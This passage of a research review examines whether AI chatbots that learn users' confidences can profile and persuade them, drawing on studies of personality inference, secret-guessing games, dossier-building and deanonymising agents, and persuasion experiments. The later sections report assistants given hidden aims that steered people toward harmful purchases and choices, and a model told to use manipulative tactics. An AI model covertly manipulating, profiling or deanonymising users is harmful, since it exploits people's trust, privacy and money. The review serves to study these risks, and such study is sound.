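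An accuracy of 61 per cent would be modest if the model had to sort people into two equal groups, where chance is 50 per cent, and good if there were three, where chance is 33 per cent. "Up to" also means that 61 per cent was the best of several results, so the typical trait came out worse. A newer model might get more from the same logs. But a company that wanted to know how agreeable its users are could get a better answer from a short questionnaire, if users were willing to fill it in.

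### Guessing what someone is hiding

Participants in the personality studies had agreed to be assessed and had little reason to hide anything. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has also tested models in deception games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to withhold information if the other player was an AI. Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, described the games in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, and called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

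The reported results of one hidden-information game cover 5,060 conversations and 35 models. People guessed the hidden information correctly about 53 per cent of the time, and the best frontier models about 57 per cent. An open model that the researchers had trained further for the task reached up to 74 per cent.

If the game has two equally likely answers, someone who never reads the conversation is right half the time. Reading it therefore gave people three more correct guesses in every hundred, and gave the best ready-made models seven more. These differences are probably real, because with one human guess per conversation, luck would seldom move the result by more than about 1.4 percentage points. But they can still be too small to rely on for any one person.

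The inference is weaker still outside the laboratory, because fewer than half of people have most kinds of secret. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are hiding a debt, and a model classifies 57 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 57 of the users with a hidden debt and 387 of those without one. A flagged user therefore has a 13 per cent chance of hiding a debt, compared with 10 per cent for a user picked at random. At 74 per cent accuracy the chance rises to 24 per cent, so about three in four flags are still wrong. An advertiser may accept those odds if a wasted advert costs almost nothing, but they would be a terrible basis for telling a man's partner that he is hiding a debt.

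Combining weak guesses can produce a more accurate one. If a system makes nine independent guesses about the same question and each has a 57 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 67 per cent of the time. At 74 per cent each, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time, and a chatbot that talks to someone for a year can make many more than nine guesses.

But real guesses aren't independent. Nine guesses based on the same conversation all lack whatever it left out, and if the man joked about being broke, the model may misread the joke nine times. Guesses from different conversations still come from the same model, with whatever stereotypes it has learned, and rely on the same man, who may tell the same half-truth every week. If all nine guesses always agree, the majority is right only as often as a single guess, 57 per cent of the time. New evidence, such as an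 overdue notice he pastes into the chat, improves a profile far more than rereading the old evidence.

The jump from 57 to 74 per cent may be the most important result in the game. It suggests that ordinary models miss usable clues, and that a company could train a model to find them. But some of the gain could be specific to the game, where thousands of players hide the same kind of thing for the same reason. Outside the game, people have many kinds of secrets, and a company would rarely have the true answers it needed to train on.

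### A dossier without a confession

A company or a stranger can also learn a lot about people who have never confided in a chatbot. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes a dossier on a named person from online sources that anyone can query. On questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, the agent matched professional investigators at one eighteenth the cost.

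爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a test in which three investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators, who could use AI and their professional tools, worked for about four hours and got 55 per cent right at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78 per cent for $70. The sample was small, and the test left out visits and telephone calls, which are a large part of an investigator's job.

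The researchers also produced dossiers on about 140 people, at roughly $100 each. The 89 who read their own in full rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. One man's dossier gave overlapping dates for two relationships, and he commented that this "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent worked out another volunteer's home address from his email domain, which abbreviated the street name and the house number.

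Almost everybody (97 per cent) found at least one mistake, which is unsurprising given that the dossiers averaged 12,800 words, but some mistakes were serious. The agent mistook a cat with a Facebook account for a volunteer's sister, and wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. Volunteers thought that 13 per cent of the false statements they assessed could do significant harm.

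An agent compiling a dossier can compare sources, whereas a chatbot's memory may rest on one person's word. In a small trial, one volunteer planted false clues online, including a thank-you to an invented girlfriend in a research paper. According to 爱范儿, the agent noted that the subject was deliberately planting false information, and dealing with the invented girlfriend used only 5 per cent more of its budget. If the man with the debt told a chatbot that his partner was called Anna when she was called Maria, the chatbot would have no evidence to the contrary.

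Someone could also combine the two sources even if the chats carried no name. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* describes an agent that received summaries of anonymous posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and correctly identified about two thirds of 338 writers. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic's AI interviewer had held with scientists. Although Anthropic had redacted the transcripts, the agent identified at least 9 of the 33 people they checked. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they describe work they have published.

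### What only a confidant learns

Public sources are most useful for facts that leave a public trace, such as an address, a marriage or a job. Before search engines, even some public facts were hard to find. Paleka and colleagues note that in 2014 the European Union's highest court ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, although the notice was public. A credit card balance normally leaves no public trace, though the cardholder's bank knows the amount and a credit reference agency may too.

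None of them knows that he is hiding it. A confidant may also learn that, along with why he ran up the debt, whether he doubts he can repay it, and that he needs the car by Monday to keep his job. These current worries, doubts and motives are often not written down anywhere until he types them. His searches might reveal some of them, but a search seldom includes an explanation, while in a chat the explanation is often the longest part.

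A test of simulated survey respondents gives a rough idea of how much a model gains from knowing more than a person's demographics. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of such methods, reports research by Park and colleagues in which models predicted how particular people would answer questions from a large American social survey. The models were right 60.4 per cent of the time when given only demographics, and 72.8 per cent when also given interviews and earlier survey answers. The people themselves gave the same answer only 79.5 per cent of the time when asked again, so the extra information closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographics-only result and the best result one could reasonably expect.

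The figure combines survey answers with a life interview, which is much richer than a typical chat history, so we can't tell from it what chats alone would add. It does suggest that asking people about themselves reveals more than sorting them by age, sex and income. Together with the weak results for personality and hidden information, it also suggests that a confidant's value lies mainly in what people state outright.

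What people say may still be out of date or wishful, like the man's plan to clear his card by Christmas. Park and colleagues also found weaker gains when they used the same information to predict economic choices with real money at stake, which resemble taking out a loan more closely than answering a survey does.

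## Whether knowing more about a person makes AI more persuasive

The worry about the stored record of the man's debt rests mostly on the fourth premise, that a profile makes influence stronger. The right test compares the same AI with and without the personal information. Several prominent experiments made other comparisons, such as between an AI and a human, or between a message that suited the reader and one that suited somebody else.

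### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person spent ten minutes debating either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers assigned sides at random, and people rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose arguments likely to convince that person.

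People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them had 81 per cent higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without those facts. The corresponding rise in probability is smaller. If 30 per cent of people agreed more with their opponent after debating a human, the odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.81 gives odds of 0.78, which is a probability of 44 per cent. An 81 per cent rise in the probability itself would have given 54 per cent. The confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26 to 161 per cent, so the true figure in this example could reasonably be anywhere from 35 to 53 per cent.

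This comparison replaces a human with an AI and adds personal data at the same time. Without the data, GPT-4 had 22 per cent higher odds than a human, which would raise the 30 per cent to 34 per cent, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Human opponents who received the six facts did no better than those who didn't.

The personal data might have added the step from 34 to 44 per cent, which the original article reported as statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced that claim because of a calculation error. The data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase (p = 0.07). In the example, GPT-4 would win over 34 to 54 per cent of people with the six facts, compared with 34 per cent without them. Only 150 people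 debated each version, which is too few to tell a large benefit from almost none.

The experiment is better evidence that a well-briefed AI can beat an ordinary person in a short debate. Even so, the humans had only three or four minutes to write each part of their case, and some had to defend a view they did not hold. Adjusting for the opponents' actual views made little difference, but Salvi and colleagues did not test professional campaigners or practised debaters.

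The transcripts give few clues about how the personal data helped, if they did. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the data, and the researchers suspect that the data affected which issues it raised. They also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, and picking the right point for a particular person may matter more when there is room for only one.

### Messages matched to personality

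Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested short written messages, mostly tailored to personality. In their first experiment, they asked an early OpenAI model for one iPhone advert aimed at "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another aimed at someone reserved and quiet. People compared the two adverts and then took a personality test. More extraverted people tended to favour the advert for extraverts. The results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. When the researchers repeated this with 471 people, the pattern held even among participants who knew that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities.

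These experiments show that the model can write to suit a personality and that readers respond to the fit. They don't show how much a company gains from matching, because they compared matched adverts with adverts written for the opposite personality. Suppose extraverts rate an advert written for them 5.2 out of 7, a good generic advert 5.1, and an advert written for introverts 4.6. Matching then adds 0.6 points compared with the introvert advert, but only 0.1 compared with the generic one.

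Matching messages to people also changed how they rated the messages more readily than how much they said they would spend. In one study, where each participant saw several adverts, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay about $33 more for an iPhone advertised with a message aimed at extraverts. In a follow-up, whose plan the researchers had published in advance, each of 320 people saw only one advert for the phone and one political speech about climate change. They rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on what they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

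Matz and colleagues compared personalised adverts with generic ones in their last study. They used 297 people's earlier test results to find each person's most extreme trait, and had ChatGPT write adverts for that trait for Nike trainers and a weekend in Rome. They count this study as further evidence for personalisation. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a related result for real political adverts that had run on Facebook in Britain. Participants in two samples, of 440 and 804 people, rated an advert as more persuasive when its predicted appeal to open-minded people was closer to their own openness. Again, the outcome was a rating of the advert, which doesn't show whether the advert changed anyone's mind.

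### What shifted opinions in a much larger experiment

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, and later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

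The researchers used personal information in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial rating and written explanation of it. In later experiments, they trained models on conversations that included such information, or used it to help select the most persuasive reply. They also added nine more details, including age, education, party, trust in AI and how important the person thought the issue was. On average, personal information increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

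Other changes to the AI made much more difference.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, for freely available models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
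| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The last row compares two versions of a model that are thought to be the same size, so the gain probably comes from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Choosing among replies also relied on post-training. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average.

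The more persuasive versions made more factual claims. Across the different instructions the researchers gave the models, each additional claim in a conversation went with a shift of about 0.3 points. If that relationship is causal, giving a model a file of personal information added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

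Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved people more than other instructions, including two that depend on understanding the individual and so are especially relevant to people who confide in chatbots. One told the model to draw out the person's views and listen before arguing, a technique that campaigners call deep canvassing. The other told it to connect the issue with the person's core moral values.

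The emphasis on facts made the models' claims less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 per cent of the claims accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

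False claims don't seem to have been the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable ones. This may be a more practical worry than tailored messages, because a long, confident list of claims is persuasive whoever reads it, and nearly a third of the claims may be wrong.

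*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, by some of the same researchers, suggested that personal information, which seemed to add little to fixed messages, might add more in a conversation. In these experiments, it added very little in conversations too. One reason may be that people revealed their views anyway during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The 0.43 points measure only what advance information added to what people revealed as they talked.

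### How persuasive AI is without personal data

Conversations shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so personal information accounts for only a small part of the models' persuasive power. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, the average shift was 15.2 points. When the researchers recontacted some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o a month later, about 40 per cent of the original shift remained.

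Whether knowing more about a person makes an AI more persuasive than a human depends on the situation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of its 12 comparisons involved personal data. The results varied a good deal between studies, and five of the comparisons used models from the GPT-3 generation, which are now very old. The average is therefore weak evidence of how today's models would compare with a person.

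In advertising, an AI did better against human writers when it wasn't tailoring adverts to personality. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, first had 400 people compare AI and human adverts written for particular personality traits. The AI's adverts won 51.1 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In a second study with 800 people, the adverts used general principles, such as citing an authority or saying that many others had bought the product, and the AI won 59.1 per cent of the time. The second study also added images, so the change of strategy may not explain the better result. The second study does show that an AI can beat human advert writers with no information about the reader.

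*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites experiments in which talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between election candidates by more than conventional video adverts usually do. The paper warns against assuming that effects would be as large in health advice. The same caution applies to loans, because signing a credit agreement may commit a person to years of payments, while moving 10 points along a scale about railway policy commits them to nothing.

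### When a tailored message misses

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. People wrote some of the posts, and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the others. Each post was either generic, tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with the opposite characteristics. Participants then decided how much of a ten-cent bonus to give to each charity.

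In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, each personalised post received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus and each generic post 11.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference but only about a quarter of a cent. The researchers used the same AI-written posts in both experiments, so a better model can't explain why the benefit was significant only in the second. They did replace the human writers in the second experiment with ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves, but the benefit of personalisation did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

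Posts written for the wrong kind of person reduced donations in the first experiment. In the second, they raised as much as generic posts (11.0 per cent of the bonus) but received fewer likes. The penalty was clearest in the persuasiveness ratings of the AI's posts. In the second experiment, personalised and generic AI posts scored almost the same (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), while wrongly personalised ones scored 4.55. Judged by these ratings, personalisation offers no benefit and risks making posts less persuasive if the profile is wrong. Judged by donations in the same experiment, it would be worthwhile even with a rather poor profile, because wrongly personalising a post barely affected the amount raised.

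Caffier and colleagues created extreme mismatches, though. A religious, right-wing older man might see a post meant for a non-religious, left-wing young woman. A system that guesses people's characteristics from their chats would more often get one wrong than all of them, and that could reduce persuasion less.

Tailoring can also fail when the information is correct. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 British adults read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget to cover the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. In some conversations it related them to the person's job, studies or hobbies, in some it was warm, with praise and emojis,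 and in some it did both.

The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Referring to people's background reduced this effect by about 7 points out of 100, and so did warmth. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. People may have found a personal reference odd from an otherwise neutral assistant. The references also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about floods, which may have diluted the argument. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of background and warmth were no longer significant.

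Tailoring had no detectable effect on participants' decisions. Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had. The city was invented and nobody had anything to lose, so people may have changed their minds more easily than they would have about their own savings. But the result fits the larger experiment, where the AI also moved people substantially and tailoring was not the reason.

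### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we look at what each team used as its comparison.

| Experiment | Personal information | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | A human without the facts | Clear advantage |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Uncertain |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality or political outlook | Mostly messages for other kinds of people | Higher ratings, less clear effect on spending |
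| Hackenburg and colleagues | Views on the issue, sometimes with demographics | The same models without the information | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics and religiosity | Generic appeals | Small gain in one experiment of two |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job, studies or hobbies | The same assistant without the references | Less persuasive, unless also warm |

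Personalised AI has the clearest advantage over humans and badly fitting messages, but the advantage shrinks or vanishes when the comparison is with the same AI without personalisation or a competent message written for everybody. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in one line of research. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which every chatbot conversation about politics was personalised, and in a later analysis, personalisation stood out as the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included people who received no personalised answers, and found no significant difference.

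The kind of information may matter too. Age and education are weak guides to which argument will persuade a particular person. Psychologists who favour personalisation argue that personality and moral values should work better. This is plausible, but the evidence relies heavily on comparisons with mismatched messages. The written explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models are closer to what a chatbot's user reveals, since they contain people's reasons in their own words, but even those added less than a point.

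One study found a larger effect when the chatbot had live measurements of people's bodies. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupils. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 53 per cent of the conversations with these measurements and 26 per cent of those without. Knowing how someone is reacting in the moment may help a persuader more than knowing what sort of person they are. But the chatbot also received different instructions when it had the measurements, and it asked fewer questions, so the data may not have caused the difference. With only 24 participants, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

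Topic is another possible explanation. In the debates with GPT-4, the advantage over humans of the version with personal data was no longer statistically significant on the issues people felt most strongly about, although the estimate was still positive. Most of this research also concerns public questions, such as whether Britain should build more railways, on which the good arguments are much the same for everybody. But whether the man should take the loan depends on what his card is costing him, so an adviser who doesn't know about the card cannot make the best case for the loan. Personal facts could therefore be more persuasive in private decisions than they have been in politics, because they are relevant to the decision.

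For political persuasion, the 0.43-point estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from by far the largest experiment and uses the right comparison. The effect is probably above zero and certainly small. The models in that study date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may make better use of a profile, but they may also be more persuasive without one.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembered

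Of these experiments, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an AI that uses what a person has told it. The Google DeepMind team asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five days and passed at least one attention check.

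The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control version kept nothing between days. The memory version received a running summary of earlier conversations. The survey version received a description of the person, written by another model from a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events. Everyone had filled in the questionnaire, so the groups differed only in the information the chatbot had and its instructions for using it. People in the memory and survey groups rated their chatbot as much more personalised than the control group did (by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations), so if personalisation had little effect on them, it was not because they failed to notice it.

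In preregistered tests by Akbulut and colleagues, personalisation had no statistically significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, whether they relied on it too much, how much they said they disclosed, how comfortable they became asking an AI for advice, or whether they regretted what they had shared. People did feel closer to the chatbot as the days went by and described their conversations as more intimate. These changes happened at much the same rate in all three groups, so they came from talking to a chatbot every day, whether or not it remembered anything.

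The one exception was that people in the survey group ended the week more comfortable asking a human expert for advice than the control group did, after the researchers adjusted for how comfortable they had been at the start (d = 0.29). The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so makes a poorer substitute for a person. This explanation is only a guess, but the result would be surprising if personal data led people to depend on AI.

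The researchers also reported more than 30 exploratory comparisons, which were not part of the trial's preregistered plan, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. One or two would probably look significant by luck alone. About eight were significant, which suggests that some of the effects are real, but we can't tell which.

Software counted how often people revealed something about themselves in each conversation. The count rose by about 0.25 a day with the memory chatbot, compared with 0.16 in the control group, which would produce a gap of about 0.4 disclosures per conversation over five days. People in the memory group did not describe their conversations as any more intimate, so they may have been sharing more without noticing, or the additional disclosures may have been trivial. If the result holds up over months, memory could do more to enlarge a chatbot's profile of its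 users than to make the chatbot persuasive.

Another result is evidence against the idea that personalised advice is harder to resist. After the first day, people in both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group did, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. The survey group's gap narrowed over the following days. The researchers suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. That cannot explain the memory group's reluctance, because its chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. However, it did have instructions on how to personalise, which the researchers acknowledge may have changed its advice.

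The third result is the one most likely to worry readers. After the last conversation, people had to think of new uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. Some suggestions were sensible and others impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those who had used the memory chatbot accepted slightly more of the sensible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). With an effect of that size, a random person from the memory group would accept more than a random person from the control group about 55 per cent of the time. The survey group's difference from the control group was smaller and not significant.

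Accepting a sensible suggestion was correct in this task. The preregistered test of excessive reliance was whether people accepted impossible suggestions, and neither personalised group did so significantly more than the control group. The trial offers only slight evidence that people who have been using a chatbot that remembers them may become a little readier to take its word. This might extend to bad advice given more skilfully, but the trial offers no evidence that it does.

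Its null results have limits too. The researchers planned for 380 people in each group, enough to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330. The trial could easily have missed an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. People also had only five days with the chatbot. Its job was to help them think about their relationships, not to persuade them of anything, and the researchers instructed it not to speculate about characteristics people hadn't mentioned. During a pilot, they had noticed the model stirring up people's emotions, and they changed the instructions to stop it. These were responsible choices, but they removed some of the behaviour that would make a confidant dangerous.

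### Confidences used against the person who shared them

None of these experiments gave an AI someone's intimate disclosures and told it to use them against that person's interest, for example by rushing the man with the hidden debt into a loan. The persuader in the political experiments had a goal but didn't know people's secrets, while the five-day trial involved personal disclosures but no goal that conflicted with the user's.

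A person's party and level of education tell a persuader little about what frightens them, so 0.43 points shouldn't be treated as an estimate of that effect or as an upper limit on it. Someone who is ashamed and short of time may respond to pressure that wouldn't affect other people, and El-Sayed and colleagues' example of frightening an anxious person relies on this. The pressure only has to stop him from comparing prices before Monday, even if it doesn't change what he believes about loans.

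The effect of personal information could also be smaller. If a chatbot mentions the man's secret while selling him something, it reveals that it is using the secret, and he might close the window. Some of the stored guesses about him will be wrong, and the donation experiments suggest that a mistargeted message can do worse than a generic one. In the political experiments, methods that relied on facts were more persuasive than those that relied on psychology. We can't infer from any of this how a frightened borrower would behave, so the size of the effect, and perhaps even its direction, is unknown.

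Researchers could test this directly by letting people talk to a chatbot for several weeks and then having it recommend the slightly worse of two small rewards. The chatbot would have access to what people had disclosed for only a random half of the participants. Researchers would have to keep the stakes low and explain the study thoroughly afterwards, which would limit how much the test could reveal about serious harm. But it would measure whether people's own disclosures help a chatbot persuade them against their interests, which these experiments leave out.

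### Small effects and large audiences

The scale at which AI operates is a good reason to worry about AI persuasion, but a weaker reason to worry about personal data in particular. A campaign or company that already has the data can add it to a prompt for almost nothing, so even a gain of 0.43 points may be worth having if it applies to millions of people. But scale multiplies the rest of the AI's persuasive effect too. In the political experiments, the average conversation's effect on opinion was about 22 times the effect of adding personal data, and that ratio doesn't change with the number of people reached.

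The other difficulty is getting people to have the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to hold long, demanding political discussions with an AI. Their participants were paid to take a survey, although they needed to complete only two turns to be paid and averaged seven. In their first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 10 points and a short written message by about 7. As a rough illustration, suppose a campaign wants to influence ten million voters, and a million of them read the message but only 100,000 finish a conversation. Averaged over all ten million, the message moves opinion by 0.7 points and the conversations by 0.1. Using personal data in the conversations would add another 0.004 points. On these assumptions, the number of people the campaign reaches matters far more than what it knows about them.

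Personal information might help a persuader reach people, by indicating whom to approach and when, or by making the conversation pleasant enough to continue. Most of these experiments could not test this, because the researchers decided who would talk to the AI and about what. The five-day trial provides a little evidence on whether people come back: about one in ten of those who completed the first day dropped out before the end, and the rate did not differ significantly between the chatbots that used personal information and the one that didn't. But participants were paid to return, so the comparison is weaker evidence about apps that people use without being paid.

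The objection about long political chats is also weaker outside politics, because people choose to go to chatbots for personal advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. The man with the debt raised the subject of the car repair himself, and the chatbot could recommend a loan in one line, so he wouldn't have to sit through an argument. But the conversations that shifted opinions most were long and full of facts, so we can't use their effect sizes to estimate how often he would take the loan after a one-line recommendation.

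## Attachment, selling and fraud: where confidences could matter most

Experiments on political opinion may miss the main risk, because sellers and thieves also have to work out whom to approach and when. Most people don't want a loan on any given day, and hardly anyone will send money to a stranger, so finding the few who might can be more useful than a slightly better argument. What people confide can help identify those few by showing when a person is vulnerable, what they fear and whom they trust.

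The man with the hidden debt needs a car by Monday, dreads his partner finding out and is asking a chatbot for advice. A lender who knew this could choose the best day to make him an offer, and could guess that he wouldn't show it to his partner, the one person who might read the small print with him.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an assistant has a reason to give bad advice. They randomly assigned 233 people to make three shopping decisions or three emotional ones. The shoppers chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

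Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the shoppers, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. For emotional problems, they were avoiding the problem, venting without reflecting, and blaming oneself.

People rated the options, talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral version of the assistant had instructions to serve the user. A second version had a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the good one. The third version had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

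| Share of decisions in which people switched | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, to a harmful option | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Shopping, to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Two cells have two figures because the paper's abstract and results section disagree. On either set of figures, the assistant with the hidden aim led to at least 26 more harmful switches per hundred shopping decisions than the neutral assistant did. Part of that gap arose because the neutral assistant steered many people towards the good option. Everyone had an assistant, so the experiment can't show how much worse off people were than if they had decided alone.

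The arrangement resembles a secret commission, so of these experiments it is the closest to a chatbot passing off a sponsored recommendation as its own advice. About 87 per cent of the shoppers who had the assistant with the hidden aim found it helpful, and only 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That figure was 29 per cent among those whose assistant also had the list of strategies, so the strategies made the assistant easier to catch without making it more effective. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10 per cent noticed anything with either manipulative version.

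The experiment shows little about how much knowing a person helps an assistant manipulate them. All three assistants, including the neutral one, had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The manipulative versions also had instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with those traits, but every manipulative version had the scores, so the experiment can't show whether the assistants used them.

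Participants also spent no money. They played an invented customer with a ready-made request, and someone spending their own wages might have looked for reviews. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to influence. Participants with lower self-esteem switched to harmful options more often (p = 0.03), but the researchers tested many traits, and each group had only about 39 people.

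### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

A much larger set of experiments measured the use of manipulative tactics separately from their results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, chose between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

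The researchers had a second model search the first model's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. The second model found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the first model had been told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had been given only the goal of persuading. These figures cover only the conversations about policy, because the researchers had checked the second model's accuracy only on those.

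The version of the model instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, but this made surprisingly little difference to what people did. On policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards and did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, where the model was most effective, both versions got more people to change which fund they favoured and to stake a small bonus on their choice. The manipulative instructions had a clear additional effect on only one financial measure, how far people moved in a direction they already leaned.

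The results for health were different. The model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The manipulative version got more people to change sides than the other version or the cards, but neither version persuaded significantly more people to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made its conversation duller, and participants did find it more repetitive on that topic.

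People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. The model may have appealed to guilt only after someone had started to resist, in which case the appeal would be a result of the resistance rather than its cause. No tactic was significantly related to what people did.

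The comparison with cards also limits what we can conclude from the financial result. People can ask about fees and risk in a conversation, so they may have acted on it because they understood more. The bonus was about £1 or $1, and the researchers told everyone afterwards that the investments were fictitious.

Still, both experiments suggest that a chatbot's hidden aim accounts for most of its influence and that psychological tricks add little. If that holds generally, a company that wanted to sell the man a particular loan would only need a chatbot set up to favor that lender, not one that plays on his fear of being found out. His confidences would then be more useful for choosing when to pitch the loan than for deciding what to say. But neither experiment involved a chatbot that the participants had come to know, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings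 that still need testing.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

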